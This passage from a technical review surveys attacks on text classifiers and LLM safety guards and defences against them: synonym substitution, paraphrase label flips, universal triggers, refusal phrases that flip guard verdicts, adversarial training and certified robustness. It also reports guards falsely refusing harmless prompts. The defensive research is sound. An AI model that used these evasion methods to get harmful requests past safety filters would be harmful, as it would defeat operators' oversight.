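The team then tightened the attack's limits on how much each new word and the whole sentence could differ from the original, until readers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on full film reviews, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on single sentences. A search with about 160 times as many queries raised the rate on single sentences only to 12.0%, which suggests that poor searching was not the main reason for the low rate there.

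Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four attacks on BERT and had crowd workers rate individual replacements in context. For Jin and colleagues' attack, which did best, the workers at least somewhat agreed that the meaning had survived in 24% of cases. An altered text keeps its meaning, by the team's definition, only if every replacement in it does. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, then

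P(meaning kept) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of keeping its meaning, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Applied to the numbers of replacements the attacks made, the formula gives about 4% for the best attack and 1% for the worst, so Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid. The formula treats replacements as independent, which they are not, but the team argues that it probably overestimates how many texts keep their meaning, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes.

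The attack tended to replace common words with rare ones. In the news training set, the median word it removed occurred 736 times and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. The classifier had seen too few examples of the inserted words to learn much about them during fine-tuning.

### What the attacker has to preserve

Whether these objections matter depends on the threat model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attacks by what the input must retain. Some attacks require changes that nobody will notice, while others allow any input that keeps the necessary content. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match might alter the video to get past a copyright detector. The viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind visible changes as long as they can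 follow the fight.

A jailbreak is like the boxing match, with the guarded model in place of the viewers. The prompt does not have to seem natural to a person, so the attacker can use clumsy grammar and any word the guarded model understands, however odd or rare. The attacker also chooses the starting text, whereas Jin and colleagues' attack had to start from a given review.

When Morris and colleagues dropped the grammar check from their strict attack, its success rate on Yelp rose only from 5.3% to 5.8%. Dropping the limit on how far a replacement word may differ from the original raised it to 74.6%. The important question for a safety filter is therefore how much the words can change before the guarded model can no longer interpret the request correctly.

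The critics are partly right. If a replacement makes a harmful request harmless, the filter should let it through, and counting that as a failure understates the filter's robustness. But human ratings are a stricter standard than an attacker has to meet. Under Hauser and colleagues' rule, a poor synonym in a minor clause makes the whole text invalid, even though the request may still be clear. A large language model can often infer the intended word, as it can with misspellings.

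The attacker can also try several wordings of a request. If each of 20 wordings had an independent 10.6% chance of success, the strict rate on single sentences, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Wordings of the same request are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10.6%.

For these sentiment classifiers, the strict success rates of 5% to 14% are a minimum, because loosening the requirement can only add successes. The original rates of 85% to 93% include many texts that had lost their meaning. The relevant rate for a safety filter could be anywhere in between, and experiments on reviews cannot determine it. A direct test would send each altered prompt that passes the filter to the guarded model and check whether the answer fulfils the original request.

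### Paraphrases and the label flip rate

A paraphrase can change the sentence structure as well as every word. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how guard models respond to ordinary paraphrases not designed as attacks. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. All six are decoder models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the results do not show how often a small encoder changes its decision. Little other evidence filled that gap. Jeon and colleagues (2026) found no systematic comparison of modern encoders with decoder judges on adversarial safety classification before their own.

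A language model paraphrased each response several times, then removed the paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. The guard gave each remaining version a safety score p between 0 and 1 and labeled it safe if p was at least 0.5. The label flip rate is the share of original responses with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label.

The label flip rate increases with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, a response with ten paraphrases would count as a flip 40% of the time. The rate measures consistency rather than correctness, so a guard that labels every response safe has a perfect rate of zero.

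Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate separately for three ranges of the original score. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, it was 50.0% for confidently unsafe responses (scores of 0.25 or below), 83.3% for ambiguous ones and 0.25% for confidently safe ones (scores of 0.75 or above). The other guards' rates were 36% to 75% in the unsafe range and less than 1% in the safe range. This is worse for an operator than the reverse would be, because a harmful answer that the guard would confidently block in one wording may pass in another.

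Some of these flips may be correct, however, because the rewriting model sometimes misjudged whether two sentences meant the same thing. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters considered only 64% of the pairs it accepted close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but identified only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. In one example from the paper, a neutral statement that people must return to their own legal jurisdictions becomes a demand that they go back to their own country. Llama Guard's safety score drops from 0.50 to 0.02, which may well be justified.

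### Training towards a shared score

To make the scores more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard on sets of paraphrases. They combined a set's n scores into one target p̂ and minimised the mean absolute distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

The method requires no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. It also takes little compute, since it trains only small matrices added to the model and runs on one GPU. The formula doesn't require a decoder, so developers could also use it on an encoder.

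Using the plain mean of the paraphrase scores as the training target can teach the guard to pass harmful text. For example, if five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where higher means safer, the guard correctly classifies the first three as unsafe. The mean is 0.52, just on the safe side, and training moves all five scores towards it. If training succeeds, the guard will consistently misclassify all five as safe.

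The flip rates show that safe responses rarely have paraphrases with low scores, so the same averaging seldom pushes them towards "unsafe". Unsafe responses often have paraphrases with high scores, and this difference probably explains why the drift is mostly in one direction. The loss does not counteract the drift, because L is zero whenever all the scores in a set are equal, whatever their value.

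Training on the mean generally raised safety scores. For some guards, no responses remained in the confidently unsafe range, so no flip rate could be reported for that range. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% of its starting value for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training on the median, which ignores extreme scores, led to similar losses of 0.6% and 1.5%, respectively.

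The target that Pinneri and Louizos recommend depends on the shape of the distribution. They convert each score to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and calculate a skewness from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

B = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

When B is clearly positive, meaning a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. When B is clearly negative, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores, it is the 40th percentile, slightly to the "unsafe" side of the median. In the example above, B is positive and the target is 0.25, so training moves all the scores towards the correct label. The method relies on the guard being right about most versions. If a harmful response gets high scores for most of its paraphrases and low scores for a few, the rule chooses a high target and training reinforces the mistake.

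| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | BeaverTails accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

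Flip rates fell for all six guards, and accuracy rose for five. Each average flip rate is the unweighted mean of the rates for three score ranges. Llama Guard's 44.5% is the mean of 50.0%, 83.3% and 0.25%, so it is not the share of all responses that paraphrasing flipped. Values such as 50.00%, 75.00% and 83.33% also suggest that some ranges contained very few responses, which would make the averages noisy.

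This measure can also improve when no decision changes. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, divides every log-odds value by the same constant, so it never changes the sign and cannot change a decision at a threshold of 0.5. In the same paper, it reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous range from 50% to 3% by moving responses from one range to another. Consistency training did change decisions, as the accuracy figures show, but part of the fall in the average rates may also come from responses moving between ranges.

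Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from the training data, including legal jargon and imitation Shakespeare. They measured flip rates for six guards in three ranges, and after training, 14 of the 18 rates fell and four rose. Three of the increases were for confidently safe responses, where the smaller Llama Guard went from 13.3% to 17.0%, the larger Llama Guard from 6.5% to 10.0%, and the larger Granite Guardian from 18.9% to 26.9%. The larger Granite Guardian's rate for ambiguous responses also rose, from 68.9% to 72.0%. All six rates fell in the unsafe range, where a flip lets through a response that the guard would otherwise block. The larger Llama Guard still flipped on 37.0% of those responses, even though the test did not search for the wording most likely to fool it.

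### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses such a search during training. It adds altered texts that fool the classifier to the training data, with their correct labels. In its ideal form, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

A(x) is again the set of permitted versions of x, and E is the average over the training examples. Since developers can seldom search all of A(x), they use the worst version that an attack finds. The result depends on how good the attack is and how often developers rerun it as the classifier changes.

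Early results for BERT disagreed. Jin and colleagues added altered texts to the training set and raised accuracy under attack on review sentences from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,382 altered texts, averaged five training runs and found no significant gain. Hauser and colleagues later compared several methods by training time and by the success rate of Jin and colleagues' attack:

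| Training method | News: hours | News: attack success | Yelp: hours | Yelp: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.3 | 85.0% | 0.5 | 90.5% |
| Near-synonyms added without running an attack | 5.6 | 52.4% | 9.1 | 29.8% |
| Altered texts collected once, before training | 45.2 | 56.2% | 56.9 | 95.1% |
| New altered texts throughout training | 160.3 | 34.5% | 107.9 | 59.5% |

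Training on altered texts collected once did not help at all on Yelp. Producing new ones throughout training worked best on news, but took about 500 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 94.6% to 92.8%. The team stopped this method early on Yelp because it took so long, so the result there may understate its benefit. A faster method replaced influential words with near-synonyms without checking whether the change fooled the classifier. It prevented between a third and two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and left accuracy almost unchanged.

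Hauser and colleagues then added a second step, where the classifier scores eight randomly reworded copies of a text and adds up the results. This reduced attack success to 3.9% on news and 4.4% on Yelp. But they tested this step only on texts produced by attacking the classifier alone. They acknowledge that they did not attack the combined system, so the low figures do not show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack. Averaging over random copies can also support a mathematical proof of robustness, but their version does not include one.

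The idea has since reached guard models. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard called DARWIN-Guard against an automatic attacker that kept developing new disguises for prompts. They started from Qwen3Guard, a decoder guard model. In each round, the attacker produced disguised prompts against the current version of the guard, which then trained on both the disguised prompt x̃ and the original x:

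L = CE(G(x̃), y) + λ CE(G(x), y)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, G(x) is the guard's output, y is the correct label, and λ was 1. The second term prevents the guard from getting worse at classifying undisguised prompts.

The training data included altered harmless prompts as well as altered harmful ones, as in the earlier retraining on misspelled comments. The resulting guard passed 80.0% of a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful requests. That share fell to 59.0% when the harmless training prompts were left unaltered, and to 25.0% when the training data had no harmless prompts. Both changes increased the share of harmful prompts the guard caught, so a comparison based on recall alone would have favored the worse guards.

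DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Training on the same number of examples from a fixed collection of altered prompts reached 89.6%, so continuing to update the attacks helped. However, these benchmarks are fixed lists that nobody wrote to defeat this particular guard. In a harder test, attacks from families excluded from training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. The final guard also blocked 20% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which would be a serious problem if many ordinary users asked such questions.

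### Detecting the replaced words

A defence can also leave the classifier unchanged and look for signs that someone has altered the text. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, an encoder that, like DeBERTaV3, was pretrained to tell original tokens from plausible replacements. Word substitution leaves much the same traces as these replacements, because a near-synonym often fits its context slightly less well than the original word.

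RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without any further training. For every token, ELECTRA estimates the probability that it is a replacement. The method hides the five most suspicious tokens behind a mask and runs the classifier on both versions of the text. If c is the label the classifier chose for the original text x, and xᵐ is the masked text, the detection score is

S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)²

where f(x)_c is the classifier's confidence in label c. RTD-Guard flags the text if S exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. An altered text usually depends on a few carefully chosen words, so hiding them causes a large change. In an unaltered text, the most suspicious tokens tend to be names and rare terms, which contribute little to the decision.

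This is an advantage over methods that mask the words with the most influence on the classifier. Those words are often the replacements in an altered text, but in an unaltered review they carry the opinion, so masking them changes the score and causes a false alarm.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a fine-tuned BERT, using news and reviews altered by four word-substitution attacks. With the false-alarm rate on unaltered texts set at 10%, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of altered ones. That range includes results for the strict attack of Morris and colleagues, whose replacements human readers had mostly accepted. A simpler detector, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, caught between 13.9% and 69.5%. The method took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone.

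A 10% false alarm rate is too high for most safety filters, because if one in 1,000 texts is an attack, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct. Technical jargon or text by non-native English speakers might raise the rate further, since both can contain words that look out of place.

The attacks in these tests also targeted only the classifier, so an attacker who takes the detector into account might do better. Zhu and colleagues left out attacks that rewrite whole sentences, arguing that they seldom succeed and often change the meaning. This is a large omission for a safety filter, because a fluent paraphrase may contain no word that looks like a replacement.

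## Universal triggers in text classifiers

The synonym attacks on BERT needed a new search for every text, often with hundreds or thousands of queries. A universal trigger is one short text that changes a classifier's decision on many different inputs when added to them. Finding a trigger takes skill and computing power, but once someone publishes one that gets past a safety filter, people with no technical knowledge can paste it into their own requests. Limiting the number of queries does little to stop them, because they don't need to search for a trigger themselves.

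The attacker adds words without changing the original request, so the guarded model can usually still understand it. An operator who discovers a trigger can block that exact text, but this helps only if the classifier has few other triggers.

### The experiments of 2019

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used white-box access to several models to search for words that shift the average decision over many inputs. They then tested the words on new inputs. Their classifiers were all older kinds of network, not fine-tuned transformers.

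In one test, a classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers excluded words that express an opinion, since adding praise to a bad review changes its meaning. Adding the same three words to every positive sentence lowered accuracy on those sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three words lowered accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive sentences, a single added word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

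The other classification task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a second sentence as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it, or doing neither (neutral). The team added one trigger word to the second sentence. They used two models to search for trigger words and kept a third for testing. The models started with accuracies of 80% to 91%, and the table gives the average drop over five trigger words for each label.

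| Correct label | First model in the search | Second model in the search | Model kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 points | 89.0 points | 90.3 points |
| Neutral | 80.9 points | 63.7 points | 64.1 points |
| Contradiction | 8.0 points | 18.2 points | 19.4 points |

The third model lost as much accuracy as the others, although the search never used it. It had the same design as the second model but different word vectors, so it was only partly unfamiliar. Transfer was less reliable in question answering, where triggers made the attacked model give a chosen wrong answer 32% to 48% of the time and did the same to three other models 4% to 50% of the time. The team also found a trigger for GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, that led the smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples and a version three times as large to do so in 58%.

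In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues later made triggers that read more like ordinary English. The triggers they found using an older network lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy by 14 to 51 points. Guard models are also vulnerable to added text. A single added token made a group of them misclassify text 44.5% of the time on average. Researchers now test whole AI systems for universal jailbreaks, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many for two developers' systems and none for two others'.

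### Words that occur mostly with one label

Wallace and colleagues traced the inference triggers to the training data. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' wording often followed patterns tied to the label. For example, they often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

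Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word w is linked to a label y:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

It compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would by chance. A value of zero means no link.

Suppose a library trains a classifier on 1,000 messages from visitors, 500 of them complaints and 500 questions. The heating failed on several Tuesdays while the library was collecting the messages, so "Tuesday" occurs in 40 messages, of which 36 are complaints. Its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "complaint" is log(0.036 / (0.04 × 0.5)) = log 1.8 = 0.59. A word that occurs only in complaints would have the highest possible value, log 2 = 0.69.

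A classifier that treats every word as independent evidence would multiply the odds of a complaint by 36/4 = 9 whenever a message contains "Tuesday". If it gives a question a 20% probability of being a complaint, or odds of 1 to 4, adding "Tuesday" raises the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability to 69%. The multiplier is the same for every message, which makes the word a universal trigger. In an encoder the effect also depends on the surrounding words, but relying on "Tuesday" still lowers the training loss. It helps equally on test messages from the same months, so an ordinary test set won't reveal the problem.

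Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the inference data by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label. Of 30 trigger words, 23 were in the top 5% for the label they pushed the model towards. The team also used three words with very high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. Each lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to below 4%. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that the data alone are enough to predict a working trigger.

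This explanation has limits. Only five of the ten words that pushed towards entailment were in the top 5%, and triggers seldom succeeded in that direction. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on word overlap between the two sentences to predict entailment, and no fixed word can match every first sentence. This may be why pairs labelled as contradictions were much harder to attack. In question answering, some trigger words never occurred near the relevant answers in the training data, and triggers built from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than inserting the wrong answer alone.

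### Why larger datasets do not remove the links

PMI can overlook common words with a slight preference for one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistical test that also takes the amount of evidence into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. The library's data might give these values:

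| Word | Messages containing it | Complaints among them | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 40 | 36 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| "for" | 600 | 345 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| "atlas" | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

PMI ranks "atlas" first because of a single message. The z value ranks it last and shows that the weak link found for the word "for" is unlikely to be chance. Gururangan and colleagues reduced the problem of rare words by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI, but this doesn't make a common word's slight preference stand out.

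Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the links between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a probability r of rejecting an example because a word appears with the "wrong" label. If the word would otherwise favour neither of two labels, the share of its occurrences with the favoured label approaches 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.2 this is 55.6%, however large the dataset. The z-statistic for the difference from 50% grows from 1.1 at 100 occurrences to 11.1 at 10,000, so the link becomes easier to detect and a model has more evidence to learn it from.

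Fine-tuned encoders learn such links between words and labels. The team gave ALBERT, a relative of BERT, single words on their own. Words strongly linked to a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2 points. The team acknowledges that a single word is an unusual input, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

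### Label-linked phrases in guard models

Training data for prompt-injection detectors have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that certain words are common in the attack examples but rare in the harmless ones. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes two encoder detectors, one of them Meta's Prompt Guard, that classified a harmless sentence as an attack because it contained one such word. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also reports false refusals from guards trained mostly on attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that, depending on the cutoff, 14% to 56% of a malicious-prompt classifier's 50 most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

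These studies are mostly about false positives. An attacker instead needs a phrase that the filter associates with harmless text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such phrases in guards that judge a language model's answers. Developers often collect harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful answers from models that comply. As a result, all 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts in one widely used dataset, WildGuardMix, are labelled "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

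The team added short refusal phrases to harmful answers without removing the harmful content. They counted how often at least one of three phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, then repeated the test with three unrelated sentences.

| Guard model | Training data | Changed by a refusal phrase | Changed by an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
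| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught 67.4% of the harmful answers before the change, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct decisions. The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 additional safe answers that refuse and also explain a danger or offer other help, and the two guards trained on Aegis2 data hardly reacted to refusal phrases in particular. This comparison supports the training data as an explanation but does not isolate its effect, because the guards also differ in size and underlying model. All nine guards in the study are decoders. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test universal triggers, or defences against them, on encoder safety filters.

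### Filtering improbable text

Early triggers were mostly strings of unrelated words, which suggests blocking text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Surprising tokens raise the perplexity, and a perplexity filter blocks texts above a threshold.

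Perplexity depends on the average loss (−log p) per token, so a long text can hide a short trigger. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average loss of 4 and three trigger tokens have a loss of 12 each. Adding the trigger to a 20-token text raises its perplexity from 55 to 155, but adding it to a 300-token text raises it only to 59. Scoring short stretches separately would avoid this, but it would also give every harmless text more chances to exceed the threshold.

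Fluent triggers defeat the perplexity filter more directly. In the inference task, the natural-sounding triggers of Song and colleagues had a lower average loss under GPT-2 than the genuine sentences. A threshold strict enough to block them would also block much genuine text. Perplexity filtering therefore helps against crude triggers but gives little protection from an attacker who knows about it.

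Other general-purpose detectors also do poorly. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) tested four of them, including one that looks for misspellings and one that looks for uncertain predictions, on a fine-tuned BERT under trigger attacks. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The uncertainty detector did worst, at 0.22 to 0.36, probably because a good trigger makes the classifier more confident than usual.

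### Balancing the training data

Another approach is to remove the links between words and labels before training. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples can easily create new links. If the library deletes all 36 complaints that mention "Tuesday", the word remains in four questions and no complaints, so it becomes a sign of a question. Adding 32 questions that mention "Tuesday" would instead make the word equally common in both groups. *CAPTURE* (2025), a follow-up to *InjecGuard*, took a similar approach and trained DeBERTaV3 detectors with several hundred harmless texts containing words that had caused false alarms.

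Developers can also edit existing examples and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, for each word, the edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of yes/no questions, the typical rate was 43%, and nearly all the detectable links between words and labels disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the links remained about as strong as before.

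In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for patterns linked to labels. A language model proposes patterns, a statistical test discards weak ones, and a further test edits each pattern out of texts to see whether the classifier relied on it. They used the results to build balanced groups of comments and retrained only the final layer of two toxicity classifiers. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the correct label and the identity a comment mentions, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, while BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The retrained classifiers treat different comments more equally, but a trigger attack might still succeed against them.

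Feng and colleagues repaired already trained guards by finding and switching off the internal components most involved in the refusal shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they examined. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that passed because of a refusal phrase fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. In the five guards that also label refusals, recall of genuine refusals fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. The team used the same three phrases for the repair and the evaluation, so a different label-linked phrase might still work.

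### Retraining on triggers and planting traps

Adversarial training can also use triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) retrained a sentiment classifier on triggers they had found, which raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The retrained classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked inputs.

Le and colleagues trained a separate detector on triggers they had found by attacking their own classifier. With BERT, it caught 83% to 95% of trigger attacks across four datasets, at false positive rates of 0.1% to 6.2%. With an older recurrent network, it caught only 36% on one of the datasets. They attribute this to the dataset having more words linked to a label than their attacks had found. Proofs of robustness to added text don't rely on a list of known triggers, but they only cover text up to a fixed length.

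Their main proposal, DARCY, deliberately plants weaknesses in the classifier. The developer chooses trap words for each label and trains the classifier to give that label to texts containing them. An attacker's search then tends to find the traps or words close to them, and a second classifier learns to recognise the traps' effect on the first classifier's final layer. With five traps per label, this caught 85% to 100% of attacks on BERT, even when the attacker avoided the most obvious candidates. False positive rates were again 0.1% to 6.2%.

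Detection fell sharply when the attacker also had access to the second classifier, regardless of the number of traps. This is a serious drawback for a safety filter whose developer publishes all its weights. The traps are also real weaknesses that the developer added, so an attacker who gets past the second classifier can exploit them.

### Varying the filter between deployments

If every operator used a different filter, a published trigger would work in fewer places. How much this helps depends on what the filters have in common. Wallace and colleagues' triggers for natural language inference transferred almost perfectly to a model with different word vectors, presumably because it had learned the same links between words and labels from the same data.

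Changing the encoder may help on some tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten label-linked patterns in inference data and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern with a very strong link to its label affected neither model, so a link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. On toxic comments, however, both encoders relied on all ten patterns tested, so replacing BERT with RoBERTa but keeping the same training comments may leave the same weaknesses.

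Different training data should help more, but classifiers for the same task can still share weaknesses. When Song and colleagues tested triggers from one sentiment classifier on another, each trained on a different collection of film reviews, accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points.

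## Certificates from random masking and deletion

Adversarial training, trigger detectors and trap words make a classifier more robust to the attacks used to test them, but a better attack may undo the improvement. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For an encoder, the most practical way to obtain one is to make thousands of copies of the text with most of the words randomly hidden or deleted, classify each copy and take the majority label. These certificates typically cover one to eight changed words.

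### Bounding all synonyms at once

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier method that analyses the network itself. The attacker may replace every word of a text with any of up to eight near-synonyms from a fixed list. The median film review then has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to check one by one.

Interval bound propagation handles them all in a single pass. For each entry of a word's vector, the method takes the smallest and largest value among the permitted words. If an entry is 0.2 for one synonym, 0.3 for another and 0.5 for a third, its interval is [0.2, 0.5]. The method then calculates how far each later quantity can vary. For a linear layer with weights aⱼ and inputs between lⱼ and uⱼ, the largest possible output is

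u = b + Σ (positive aⱼ) uⱼ + Σ (negative aⱼ) lⱼ

and swapping uⱼ and lⱼ gives the smallest. A weight of −2 turns the interval [0.2, 0.5] into [−1.0, −0.4]. Similar rules cover the other operations up to the final score. If the whole interval for that score is on the correct side of the threshold, the classifier decides correctly on every permitted version.

The intervals are too wide to be useful unless training keeps them narrow. Jia and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and its upper bound. The table shows the effect on a small convolutional network that classified film reviews.

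| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the interval bound in the loss | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two figures in the last row determine robust accuracy to within a percentage point. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

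In a deep transformer the intervals quickly become too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. Attention, which combines information across tokens by averaging their vectors with softmax weights, causes this problem in every layer. Suppose a text has 50 tokens and each one's raw attention score is between −2 and 2. Each weight can then range from 0.04% to 53%. The 50 weights must add up to 100%, but the next calculation treats their intervals as independent and allows all of them to be 53% at once, a total of about 2,600%. Each further layer starts from wider intervals than the one before.

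Jia and colleagues suspected that long chains of calculation had this effect in their recurrent networks, but they did not test a deep transformer. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, say the method is hard to scale to BERT because the bounds are loose.

Jia and colleagues found that synonym lists overlap too much for the simpler approach of giving all synonyms the same vector so that swapping them changes nothing. Linking every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included both "excellent" and "terrible".

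### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each and returns the most common label. The proof concerns only how much an attacker can change the collection of copies. It doesn't involve analysing the network, so the original classifier can have any size or design.

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) made the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. They tested the method on film and Amazon reviews and describe it as the first to reach a practically meaningful certified accuracy on BERT. As with interval bounds, the guarantee holds however many words the attacker replaces, provided each replacement is on the defender's list. Zeng and colleagues object that the defender cannot choose the attacker's list of replacements. Some attacks consider up to 50 candidates for a word,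 others generate candidates with BERT, and others misspell words.

RanMASK limits how many words can change but not what replaces them. Each masked copy of a text keeps k of its L words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with the mask token that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. Let p be the share of all possible copies that the classifier labels "harmful".

Now suppose an attacker changes d words. If a copy hides all d positions, it is identical whether it came from the original text or the altered one, so it gets the same label. There are C(L, k) ways to choose the visible words, and C(L − d, k) of them avoid the changed positions. A random copy therefore shows at least one changed word with probability

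Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

In the worst case, the classifier labelled all of these copies "harmful" before the change and labels all of them "harmless" afterwards. The share of "harmful" labels then falls from p to p − Δ. The majority decision is certain to survive if

p − Δ > 1/2

For a 50-word prompt with five words visible in each copy, the condition works out as follows.

| Words changed, d | Chance that a copy shows a changed word, Δ | Share of "harmful" labels needed |
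|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.192 | above 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.276 | above 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.353 | above 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.423 | above 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.487 | above 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.546 | impossible |

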